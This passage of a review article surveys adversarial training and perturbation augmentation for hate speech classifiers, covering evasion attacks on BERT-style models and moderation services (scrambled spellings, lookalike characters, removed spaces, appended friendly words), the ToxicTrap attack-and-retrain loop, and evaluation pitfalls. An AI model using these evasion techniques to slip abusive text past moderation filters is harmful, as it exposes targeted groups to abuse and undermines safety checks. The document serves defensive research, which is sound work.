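# Adversarial training and perturbation augmentation for hate speech classifiers

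## Hate speech classifiers and the idea of training on attacks

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Platforms and publishers use these classifiers because people post far more than human moderators can read. Research on the subject also covers related categories, chiefly "toxic" comments, personal attacks and offensive language. The boundaries between these categories vary between datasets, and several of the best-known robustness experiments concern toxicity in this wider sense.

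Someone whose insult is blocked by a hate speech classifier can double a letter or change a word and try again, and readers will still understand it. An adversarial example is a text that someone has made or chosen so that a classifier labels it wrongly, although a human reader would label it correctly. An obvious remedy is to collect such texts, label them correctly and train the classifier on them.

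### From a post to a score

For several years the standard hate speech classifier was a fine-tuned transformer. A transformer is a neural network that first learns from a very large amount of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its variant RoBERTa appear in most studies from before 2025.

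The classifier first splits the post into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own entries, and the tokenizer builds rarer words from fragments. BERT's tokenizer splits the text at spaces and looks up each word. If a word is missing, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches its beginning, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT). Twelve layers then revise each token's numbers based on the tokens around it. A special marker at the front of the text passes through the same layers, and its final numbers serve as a summary of the whole post. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) followed the usual design and added one linear layer that uses this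 summary to separate offensive from safe messages.

The classifier outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The threshold need not be 0.5. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, picked the value that gave the best results on their training data, and a platform worried about wrongful removals can set it higher.

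A single wrong letter can change how BERT splits a word into tokens. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give the example of "nature", which is in BERT's vocabulary, and "natuee", which is not. The tokenizer breaks the misspelling into "nat", "ue" and "e". No combination of those three embeddings comes near the embedding of "nature", so the later layers receive the wrong input. When Kumar and his co-authors replaced 5% of the characters in film reviews with their keyboard neighbours, BERT's F1 score (explained below) for telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell from 0.93 to 0.79. At 10% it was 0.62. The scores fell even though the training reviews contained the same kind of noise as the test reviews. Typos could do more harm in hate speech detection, because an insult may have only one word that gives it away, while a film review has many that reveal its opinion.

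### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it lets through. Suppose that 100 posts out of 1,000 are hateful and that a classifier produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts (100) | 60 | 40 false negatives |
| Harmless posts (900) | 20 false positives | 880 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. It is always closer to the lower of the two values. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.97. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.82.

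Accuracy in this example is 94%, which sounds excellent, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%. Averages that weight each class by its size have the same flaw. Dinan and colleagues compared BERT with a much simpler classifier on a set of Wikipedia comments and found weighted F1 scores of 96.7% and 94.8%, but on the offensive class alone the scores were 83.4% and 71.4%.

People who try to evade a filter want false negatives, so most robustness studies measure recall. But a classifier can raise recall just by flagging more posts, which adds to false positives that were already common. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) traces many of these false positives to words such as "gay", which appear so often in abusive training examples that models treat the words themselves as evidence of abuse. Posts that quote hate speech in order to respond to it are wrongly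 flagged for a similar reason.

### Ways past a filter

The worry about evasion dates from early 2017, when Google and its sister unit Jigsaw had just launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. (According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026.) In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the rude words in sample sentences from the service's website. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one sentence's toxicity score from 84% to 20%. The attack required no knowledge of the model beyond the scores it returned. They also found false alarms, since the same sentence with "not an idiot" still scored 73%. They suggested training on altered words as a defence, but doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word.

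A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) automated the idea in *All You Need is "Love"* and tested it on seven published classifiers. Their most effective attack deleted the spaces from a hateful post and added the word "love". It reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for the five classifiers that worked on whole words, and from 0.75 to just over 0.5 for the two that worked on short runs of characters.

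Spelling attacks include transposed letters, digits in place of letters, lookalike characters from other alphabets, and stray dots or spaces. They all exploit the tokenizer by turning a word the model learned in training into fragments that don't help it classify the text. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which misspellings reduced BERT's performance considerably more than inserting or removing entire words did.

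Word swaps replace a telling word with a correctly spelled synonym that the model associates less strongly with abuse. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one such swap in "The village idiot" lowered the toxicity score from 93% to below 0.1%.

Gröndahl and colleagues fooled hate speech classifiers by appending between 10 and 50 random words to hateful posts, which left the insults unchanged. They explain that a classifier adds up evidence from the whole text, so friendly words offset hostile ones. To a reader, though, one hateful sentence makes a post hateful, and pleasant text around it does little to change that.

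Offensive messages that are expressed indirectly contain no suspicious words that need disguising. When Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe, they used phrases like "snakes hiding in the grass". In a sample of 100 such messages, none contained profanity and 19 used figurative language. Among 100 messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, 13 contained profanity and 11 used figurative language. A program that shuffles letters or looks up synonyms cannot produce indirect messages like these, so defenders have had to get them from people and, more recently, from language models.

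### The worst permitted change

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label, both drawn from the data *D*. The model's parameters are θ, and *S* is the set of permitted changes δ. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part of the formula is an attack, which finds the permitted change to a given input that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer part is training, which chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss under those worst changes. In practice, the attack runs against the current model, the model trains on the results,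 and the cycle repeats.

The formula is appealing because if the loss on an input is small even for the worst change in *S*, no change in *S* can fool the model on that input. This guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the worst change, and it does not cover changes outside *S*.

For images, *S* is fairly easy to define, because a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat when every pixel shifts by a tiny amount. Words can't be shifted this way, so for text *S* is an enormous list of possible rewritings. A post of twenty words with ten synonyms each has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions. Attacks therefore don't try them all, and typically rank the words by importance and replace them one at a time until the label changes.

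A bigger problem than size is that the formula holds the label *y* fixed while the input changes, even though changing one word can change the correct label. Removing "not" from "They are not idiots", for example, makes it an insult. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators make such edits on purpose, for instance by changing the target of a hateful sentence from "black people" to "the local council". The result is a contrastive example, a minimally edited text whose correct label is the opposite of the original's. If *S* includes edits like these, the model is trained on wrong labels, but an *S* narrow enough to exclude them all probably also excludes many of the edits real evaders make.

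Researchers use constraints to limit which altered texts count as adversarial examples. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists four common ones: the new text should keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original character by character, and not look suspicious in its context. Bespalov and colleagues turned such constraints into automatic checks, including a 10% cap on the share of words changed, a minimum similarity score from a separate language model, and a rule that a replacement be the same part of speech. These checks don't always work. One of the "toxic" adversarial examples that Bespalov and colleagues print replaces a crude word for a band's arena tour with "wild", so a classifier that labels the new sentence non-toxic is arguably right.

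Human judges are the better test of whether an altered text keeps its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate how well a change preserves the meaning, from 1 to 5, and accepting the change only if the average reaches 4. In a check with ten participants and 200 comments, Kurita and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the toxicity ratings of original and altered versions. This is reassuring, but with two ratings for each version, the check could have missed a modest effect.

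Some of the standard constraints also fit hate speech poorly. A sentence with its spaces removed is ungrammatical and looks odd, but as Gröndahl and colleagues point out, the writer mainly wants the message to reach its target, even if reading it takes some effort. A set *S* limited to fluent prose excludes such posts.

### With and without consulting the model

Plenty of work called adversarial training has no inner maximization. Gröndahl and colleagues doubled their training set with randomly altered copies, and Kurita and colleagues applied the same kind of noise to the training texts as to the test texts. Both call this adversarial training. A more exact name is perturbation augmentation, which means adding copies with small, supposedly harmless changes without testing which changes make the model fail. Adversarial training in the narrower sense uses examples that a person or an algorithm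 found or wrote because they defeat the model.

Typos chosen by an attacker can be much harder for a model to handle than random ones. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a typo in one randomly chosen word lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9% to 86.1%, while a typo in the word to which the model was most sensitive lowered it to 69.0%. Random noise mostly affects words that matter little to the prediction, so training on it gives a model few examples of the typos an attacker would choose.

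An intermediate method is to attack the original model once, add the successful attacks to the data, and train a new model on the mixture. Its weakness is that the attacks were made for the original model's parameters, not the new model's. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) cleanly compares this method with regenerating attacks throughout training, although on data other than text. At the largest perturbation size reported, 46.8% of new attacks succeeded against a simple classifier trained on a fixed batch of attacks, compared with 2.4% when the attacks were regenerated.

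### Old attacks and new ones

The same issue also affects evaluation. A fixed adversarial test uses examples made earlier, usually against another model or an earlier version of the same one. In a renewed attack, the tester runs the attack again on the retrained model.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed how much accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples can differ from accuracy under a new attack. They fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentences and attacked it with TextFooler, a program that substitutes synonyms until the prediction flips. Accuracy fell from 92.04% to 5.66%, which means the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack turns into errors, was about 94%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the starting values and the order of examples but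 adds no defence. The second copy scored 45.36% on the adversarial sentences made for the first, but only 3.46% when it was attacked directly. A researcher using only the fixed test could have concluded that a useless defence raised accuracy by 40 points. Some published papers did not make clear which kind of test they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email their authors to find out.

By 2018, Perspective similarly gave all the previous year's altered sentences higher scores, and the score for the one with "idiiot" had risen from 20% to 94%. Gröndahl and colleagues then applied their own attack to the nine original sentences and brought every score below 40%, the service's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

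Fixed tests can also mislead when the model under study helped to select the examples. In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, crowdworkers wrote messages in rounds, with retraining in between. In the third round, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the version retrained after round two. Both classifiers therefore missed every offensive message in the third-round test set, so their recall and F1 are zero. The version retrained after round one had no part in that selection, and it scored 32.1%. Taken at face value, the table would suggest that a further round of training had destroyed the model's ability. An improvement from zero on such a test also exaggerates what retraining achieved. A fairer starting point is a comparable model that did not help choose the examples.

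Even a renewed attack is a fairly weak test if it only reruns a standard program. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for the field, asks for attacks adapted to the particular defence, assuming the attacker knows how it works. It also asks researchers to state exactly what the attacker can do and to report clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on text that nobody has altered to fool the model.

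### The usual datasets

Two collections supply much of the ordinary text. The Jigsaw comments, popularized by a public competition in 2018, are about 215,000 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers labelled them for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate, and 9.5% are labelled toxic. Only the identity hate label corresponds closely to hate speech. Kurita and colleagues observe that no toxicity filter was in place when people wrote these comments, so the writers had no reason to disguise anything. A model trained only on this collection therefore gets few examples of deliberate evasion.

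The Davidson tweets, published by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017, separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing phrases from a hate speech lexicon and labeled each by a majority vote of three crowdworkers. The version that Gröndahl and colleagues used has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. Classifiers have trouble learning the distinction from so few hateful examples, and results depend heavily on whether a study keeps all three classes or merges two of them. Classifiers trained on other data also have trouble with the distinction. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five of them on the offensive tweets, and four labeled most of the tweets hateful.

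HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, each testing one ability, such as recognising hate with altered spelling or not flagging a post that quotes hate to condemn it. Its developers chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society organisations. They wrote the cases to a plan and did not keep only those that had fooled a particular model, so no classifier is guaranteed to fail them all. Because 69% of the cases are hateful, far more than on any ordinary platform, a program that flags everything gets 69% accuracy. The scores for the separate groups are more informative than the total because they show whether a model has learned to recognise misspelled hate or has only begun to flag more posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages, with 27 groups in each except Mandarin, which has 25.

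## Training on randomly perturbed text

Perturbation augmentation is the easiest way to train on disguised text, because it doesn't require querying the classifier or writing new examples. It depends on guessing how people will disguise their posts, and the studies differ mainly in how researchers make that guess.

### Noise aimed at toxic words

Kurita and colleagues imagined an evader who can't see a classifier's parameters or scores, but who notices which posts it flags and can download public datasets. Such a person would disguise the words most likely to cause trouble, so the first step was to find those words. Kurita and colleagues took 1.78 million comments from a second Jigsaw collection, released in 2019, and fitted a logistic regression to the toxicity labels:

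$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that a comment is toxic, *x*ᵢ records the presence of word *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight the model learns for that word, and *b* is a constant. A word with a positive weight raises *p*. The list consisted of the 50,000 words with the highest positive weights, with "idiot" at the top. A list this long is bound to contain many words that are usually harmless (even the top hundred include "ridiculous" and "clowns"), but it still lacked some obvious profanities.

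Whenever a listed word appears in a post, the program picks one of three alterations at random:

- Scrambling leaves the first and last letters in place, divides the inner letters into groups of three and shuffles each group. "Idiot" might become "iodit".
- Lookalike substitution goes through the word character by character and replaces each one, with a probability of 20%, with a similar-looking character from another alphabet.
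- Near-neighbour replacement looks in a vocabulary for the closest different entry, measured by how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace. The result usually resembles a common misspelling.

The 20% setting applies to each character, so lookalike substitution alters a much larger share of words. A five-letter word stays intact only if all five characters do, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The program therefore alters about 67% of the five-letter words to which it applies this operation, and about 89% of the ten-letter words. Since a third of the five-letter words stay intact, even a noisy post may still contain an unaltered insult.

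Near-neighbour replacement can produce flawed training data because the nearest entry may be a real word with a different meaning. The altered copy keeps its "toxic" label even if the replacement removed the toxic word, so the classifier may learn to treat a harmless word as toxic.

The program also adds distractors, which are harmless words repeated from the post. It cuts the post at a random point, finds the longest run of unlisted words that starts in each part, and appends these runs to the end of the post. With both kinds of noise, "This guide was written by an idiot" might become "This guide was written by an iodit this guide was written by".

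### How much the training recovered

Kurita and colleagues tested several classifiers on clean and noisy Jigsaw comments, then retrained them on comments with the same noise. The figures are recall on toxic comments. FastText builds word embeddings partly from word fragments, and ELMo is an older language model that processes words letter by letter.

| Classifier | Clean test | Noisy test | Noisy test after training on noise |
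|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 |
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.696 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 |

On Jigsaw, BERT lost 31 points of recall and regained 16, about half, after training on noise. It did worse on OffensEval, a set of tweets of which a third are offensive. Its recall fell from 0.721 to 0.342, and training on noise raised it to only 0.446, recovering about a quarter of the loss. One likely reason is that BERT had 159,000 training comments from Jigsaw but only about 13,000 tweets from OffensEval, so it saw far fewer disguised versions of each insult.

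Part of the gain on Jigsaw came from flagging more comments. BERT's F1 on the noisy comments rose only from 0.596 to 0.614, which, given the recall figures, implies that precision fell from about 0.59 to 0.51. But the classifier also got better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.901 to 0.940, and AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold. On OffensEval, the implied precision did not fall.

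Altered spellings caused almost all of the drop in recall. BERT's recall on Jigsaw was 0.608 with spelling noise alone, hardly better than with both kinds of noise, but 0.882 with distractors alone. Kurita and colleagues explain that disguising a word removes the evidence of toxicity, while adding harmless words only dilutes it. A transformer can still detect an intact "idiot" in a longer comment.

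Training on spelling noise alone raised recall under that noise from 0.608 to 0.697. BERT had higher recall, 0.765, when it was trained and tested on both kinds of noise, even though that should be the harder test. Differences of a few points between these settings probably mean little.

These results also come from favourable conditions, since the same program and word list produced the noise in both training and testing. Kurita and colleagues say that having to know the evader's word list is a major limitation, because an evader can easily change it. Training on noise also slightly lowered BERT's F1 on clean text.

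### Repairing words before classifying them

A classifier trained on altered copies must learn more or less separately that "iodit", "idoit" and every lookalike version are the same insult. Kurita and colleagues tried to avoid this with a contextual denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a sentence's original words from a noisy version.

The autoencoder is a small transformer with six layers. Instead of looking up fragments in a vocabulary, it builds each word's embedding from its letters, so a misspelled word still has much in common with the correct one. During its training, the noise program alters 70% of the words and hides another 10% of the positions completely, and the model predicts what originally stood in each place. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ are the original words and *x̃*₁, …, *x̃*ₜ the noisy ones, training in effect minimizes

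$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_t)$$

Each prediction depends on the whole noisy sentence. This matters because some disguised spellings are real words. "Duck" may be a bird or a profanity with one letter changed, and only the neighbouring words can show which.

This formula contains no toxicity label, so the autoencoder can learn from any text. Kurita and colleagues trained it on a large collection of web pages along with the 2019 comments. They then passed its internal representations, joined to fastText embeddings, to a separate classifier that learned toxicity from labelled comments. Augmentation, by contrast, adds disguised words only to labelled posts, and only words that the defender thought to disguise. A defender using the autoencoder must still anticipate the kinds of misspelling, but not which words will be misspelled.

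The autoencoder's benefit was modest. When the classifier itself was trained without noise, recall under spelling noise was 0.642, compared with 0.608 for BERT. Processing text as characters is evidently not enough by itself, since ELMo does so too and lost more of its recall under the combined noise than the autoencoder did. With distractors, BERT had higher recall than the autoencoder (0.882 against 0.810). After both had trained on the combined noise, BERT was slightly ahead on Jigsaw (0.765 against 0.733) and well behind on OffensEval (0.446 against 0.596).

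Kurita and colleagues averaged the two models' probabilities because the models failed on different kinds of noise. If BERT misses a misspelled insult that the autoencoder recognises, a high score from the autoencoder can raise the average above the threshold. When trained on noise, the ensemble had the best recall on noisy text, at 0.799 on Jigsaw and 0.604 on OffensEval. Its implied precision on Jigsaw was about the same as BERT's, so it did not gain recall simply by raising more false alarms. Averaging any two models tends to help, though, so a pair of BERTs would have been a useful comparison. AUC rose only from 0.940 to 0.942 on Jigsaw, but on OffensEval it rose from 0.769 for either model alone to 0.827.

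### Which alterations a classifier can learn

Gröndahl and colleagues had already retrained classifiers on their own perturbations in 2018. They used one alteration at a time, which makes it easier to see why some alterations are harder to learn than others. They added one altered copy of every training text, hateful or not. The table gives F1 on the hateful class for two of their seven classifiers. One works on short runs of characters and was trained on personal attacks from Wikipedia (clean F1 0.75). The other is an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, trained on racist and sexist tweets (clean F1 0.70).

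| Alteration | Character model, before retraining | Character model, after | Word model, before retraining | Word model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Space inserted in each word | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words appended | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
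| Words from harmless posts appended | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

For a model that works on whole words, the results depend largely on how many disguised forms a word has. The rule for digits always turns a given word into the same string, so the model only has to learn one new entry per word, and retraining fully repaired the damage. Swapping two inner letters gives three possible typos for "idiot" but can give 28 for a ten-letter word. The training copies will include only a few of those 28, so retraining repaired less of the damage.

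Removing all the spaces turns a whole post into a single unknown word. Training on such a post could help only if exactly the same post appeared again, and the word models' scores stayed at or near zero. The character models avoid this problem because most short runs of letters remain when the spaces are removed. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that switching to a character model protects against their attacks better than retraining does. They also found that deleting every space in both training and test texts was a simple alternative to augmentation for these models. This made changes to spacing harmless and lowered F1 by at most three points.

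Retraining also worked well against appended words. The copies of both hateful and harmless texts ended in friendly words, so those words stopped being useful evidence of harmlessness. Retraining failed for a classifier trained on the Davidson tweets with all three classes. Before retraining, appending words from inoffensive tweets reduced its F1 only from 0.50 to 0.45, but after retraining the score was 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the small share of hateful tweets in that dataset. Because there were so few, the added words probably appeared mostly in the other classes, which would have led the model to associate them with those classes.

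A ready-made spell checker handled typos about as well as retraining did on several of the datasets. On the smallest, with 414 hateful tweets, it restored F1 only to 0.43, compared with 0.61 for retraining.

### Invented noise in 2025 and 2026

Random typos still make transformer classifiers less accurate if they haven't been trained to handle them. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters in a sample of tweets lowered RoBERTa's F1 by 21 points, to 76%. At that rate, 56% of five-letter words lose at least one letter.

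*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of alteration to Jigsaw comments, including inserted symbols, repeated letters, abbreviations and surrounding text meant to sound authoritative. Perspective averaged 64.7% accuracy across the nine and OpenAI's moderation service 62.5%, both about a quarter lower than on ordinary text. A BERT classifier trained on all nine kinds averaged 85.9%. The comparison favours BERT, which was trained on comments from the same collection with the same alterations, but it suggests that one model can learn to handle many kinds of noise at once.

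BERT did worse when it was trained on the nine kinds of noise one after another than when it was trained on all of them at once, and its average at the end was only 78.3%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since training on a new kind of noise overwrites some of what the model had learned about earlier ones. A platform that updates its classifier whenever a new trick appears would do better to keep the old examples in the training set. Kang and colleagues' own method replays a few old examples and uses a language model to work out what the garbled text probably means. It reached 86.5%, barely above training on all nine kinds at once.

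*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier trained on text with lookalike letters, digits in place of letters and missing diacritics. Six spelling attacks still reduced its average macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, even though three of them used the same alterations as the training text. A program that reverses common disguises before classification then recovered 6.9 of the 9 lost points with no further training. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because the same developers wrote both the attacks and the rules for undoing them.

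### Spellings collected from real users

Instead of inventing misspellings, researchers can collect the ones people use. None of these studies compared the same classifier trained on equal amounts of collected and invented spellings, so the evidence on which works better is indirect. It suggests that collected spellings work better for detecting hate speech from ordinary users, and that a mixture of both works better against someone who runs an attack program.

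Computer-generated misspellings often differ from the ones people write. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used several attack programs to generate variants of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million online news comments. Only 7.1% of the variants from TextBugger, a program designed to imitate human typos, appeared there. For two programs that rely on accents and lookalike characters, the figures were below 0.3%. People also alter words in ways that a letter-shuffling program doesn't, such as hyphenating them ("de-pres-sion"), stretching them ("diiirty") or using capitals to bring out a second meaning ("democRATs").

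Le and colleagues built a tool called ANTHRO to find such spellings automatically. A disguised word usually still sounds like the original, so ANTHRO gives every word in more than 18 million texts a code based on its sound. In the usual setting, the code keeps the first two letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. It treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both get the code DI630. To find variants of a word, ANTHRO takes the words with the same code that differ from it by no more than a set number of letter changes. This produced more than 600,000 spellings.

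Human raters judged that ANTHRO's altered sentences preserved the original meaning better than TextBugger's. Preserving meaning is useful for training as well as for attack. TextBugger can turn "dumb" into "dub", and a training copy with that change may no longer match its label.

To test the defence fairly, Le and colleagues assumed that the defender could not see the attacker's collection, so the defender gathered a separate one from the news comments and added one altered copy of each training text. The defender chose the spellings by attacking the model, which makes this adversarial training in the narrower sense. Le and colleagues then attacked the retrained BERT with the attacker's collection. The attack success rate fell from 72% to 41% on Jigsaw comments, from 82% to 30% on the Davidson tweets and from 71% to 35% on a set of Wikipedia personal attacks.

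Retraining protected the model much less when the attacker could also use TextBugger's invented spellings. On Jigsaw, the combined attack succeeded 82% of the time before retraining and 72% afterwards. On the Wikipedia attacks, the rate fell from 88% to 67%. The model had learned a lot about how people write from the collected spellings, but an attacker who can try many candidates needs only one that the model hasn't learned.

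Most users don't run such a search, and the retrained model did better in a milder test. Le and colleagues replaced random words in 200 toxic comments with variants written by real users. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when half the words in each comment were replaced, while the retrained BERT's score hardly changed. The score, which they call precision, is probably the share of comments that the classifier labeled toxic, since every comment was toxic.

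For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), experts in Korean linguistics studied disguised text from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and wrote rules for producing more of it. The rules cover changes that preserve a word's sound, lookalike symbols, switches to another script, reordered syllables and inserted emojis. Lee and colleagues applied two to four of these at a time to 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, scored an F1 of 53.7 on the disguised sentences after training on ordinary ones and 89.6 after training on disguised ones, and the change made it no worse on ordinary text. Real examples are a firmer basis for the rules than guesswork, but the same rules generated the test sentences, so the result doesn't establish how well the model would handle disguises that users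 think up themselves.

Training on invented noise seems to help classifiers handle real users' spellings to some extent. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) introduced a test set of toxic text with spellings that real users wrote and human checkers verified. Kang and colleagues used it to test classifiers trained only on their nine invented alterations, and most did better than 67.2%, the best result in the original benchmark. The training comments and methods also differed, so the noise may not explain all of the improvement.

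Kang and colleagues found that their classifier did better on the real spellings when trained on roughly 20% to 60% of the invented examples than on all of them. They suggest that their alterations are more extreme than what people usually write, so a model that learns them too thoroughly adapts to the wrong kind of text. Kurita and colleagues cite a similar result from machine translation, in which Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that training on synthetic typos helped with similar typos but not with naturally occurring errors.

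## Training on perturbations found by attacking the model

An attack program tests changes to a text on the classifier, and the defender trains the classifier on the changes that cause errors. Programs that alter words at random or from a fixed list skip this test, so their changes may not affect the classifier's output.

### The attack-and-retrain loop

The program starts with a toxic text that the classifier flags. It ranks the words by how much the toxicity score changes when it hides or deletes each one in turn. In "Our mayor is a total idiot", hiding "mayor" might leave a score of 0.95 almost unchanged, while hiding "idiot" might lower it to 0.10 (invented figures), so the program tries to replace "idiot" first. It lists candidate replacements, such as misspellings and words of similar meaning, discards any that break its rules on meaning and grammar, and tests the rest on the classifier.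 If the classifier labels any of the resulting texts harmless, the search ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the most effective replacement and moves to the next word in the ranking, until it succeeds or reaches its limit on changes.

This is a greedy search, so the program never revisits a choice. For a post of twenty words with ten candidates each, ranking the words takes 20 runs of the classifier and each altered word takes ten more, so changing two words takes about 40 runs. Greedy search can miss combinations of changes that would have worked, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe from attack.

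Retraining then minimizes the loss on both versions of each text:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,L(\theta,A(x),y)\big]$$

*A*(*x*) is the altered text that the attack found, and λ sets its weight. This formula keeps the original texts in the training data, unlike the worst-case formula from image recognition. *A*(*x*) is also only the first change that worked, which may not be the worst one. Both terms use the same label *y*, so the method assumes that the attack hasn't changed the correct label.

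### ToxicTrap on tweets and comments

Bespalov and colleagues built an attack of this sort, called ToxicTrap, and used it for training. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a toxic text as harmless. Changing the label of a tweet from hateful to offensive is not enough, and if a classifier assigns several labels, such as "insult" and "threat", the attack has to remove them all.

They attacked three classifiers, retrained each on the successful attacks, and then attacked the retrained versions. Each table cell shows the figures before and after retraining.

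| Classifier | Attack success rate | Classifier runs per text | Share of words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, three classes | 72.2% → 11.2% | 48 → 75 | 19% → 33% |
| Jigsaw comments, toxic or not | 99.3% → 60.3% | 48 → 104 | 7% → 13% |
| Jigsaw comments, several labels | 98.8% → 71.7% | 49 → 91 | 7% → 12% |

These are renewed attacks, so the improvement is not an artefact of old examples. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the attack on the retrained tweet classifier ranked words by hiding or by deleting them. With deletion throughout, success fell from 71.5% to 22.0%, which is still a large drop.)

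On Jigsaw, most attacks still worked after retraining. One likely reason is that less than 5% of the Jigsaw comments are offensive or hateful, compared with about 83% of the training tweets. A classifier that detects no clear evidence in a text tends to predict the more common class, which is "harmless" for the comments and "offensive" for the tweets. An attacker on Jigsaw therefore only has to hide the evidence of abuse, which may not be enough on the tweets.

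Attack success rates also leave out toxic texts that the classifier misses without any attack. The simpler Jigsaw classifier originally flagged about 60% of the toxic comments in the test set. If retraining kept that share roughly unchanged, the classifier would catch about 24% of all toxic comments under the renewed attack. The same calculation for the tweets gives about 86%.

The 11.2% figure comes from a fairly quick, greedy search. Against the original tweet classifier, a slower search that tracked several partly altered versions of a tweet at once succeeded 90% of the time, using about nine times as many runs as the greedy one. Bespalov and colleagues report only greedy attacks on the retrained classifiers, and the slower search would probably have succeeded more often there too. They also trained a classifier on several attacks at once, mainly to test it against an attack it had not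 seen.

### A limit of 10% and an average of 33%

ToxicTrap is supposed to alter no more than 10% of the words in a text, but the averages on the tweets are 19% and 33%. Short texts explain part of the gap. A strict limit would forbid any change to a text of fewer than ten words, so the program presumably always allows at least one changed word, which is a third of a text like "The village idiot".

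But a one-word minimum could produce an average of 33% only if the typical tweet had about three words. In a twelve-word tweet, 33% means four altered words. Either the program allowed several changes in short texts or the 10% limit did not apply in this experiment. The captions of the retraining results mention the part-of-speech rule but not the limit, and even on the longer Jigsaw comments, the average was above 10% after retraining.

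Some of the attacks counted in the remaining 11.2% success rate may be false successes. Changing four words out of twelve can easily change what a tweet says, and if the new tweet is harmless, the classifier was right to let it through. The original 72.2% may also include false successes, though probably a smaller share, since those attacks changed fewer words.

### When the insult disappears

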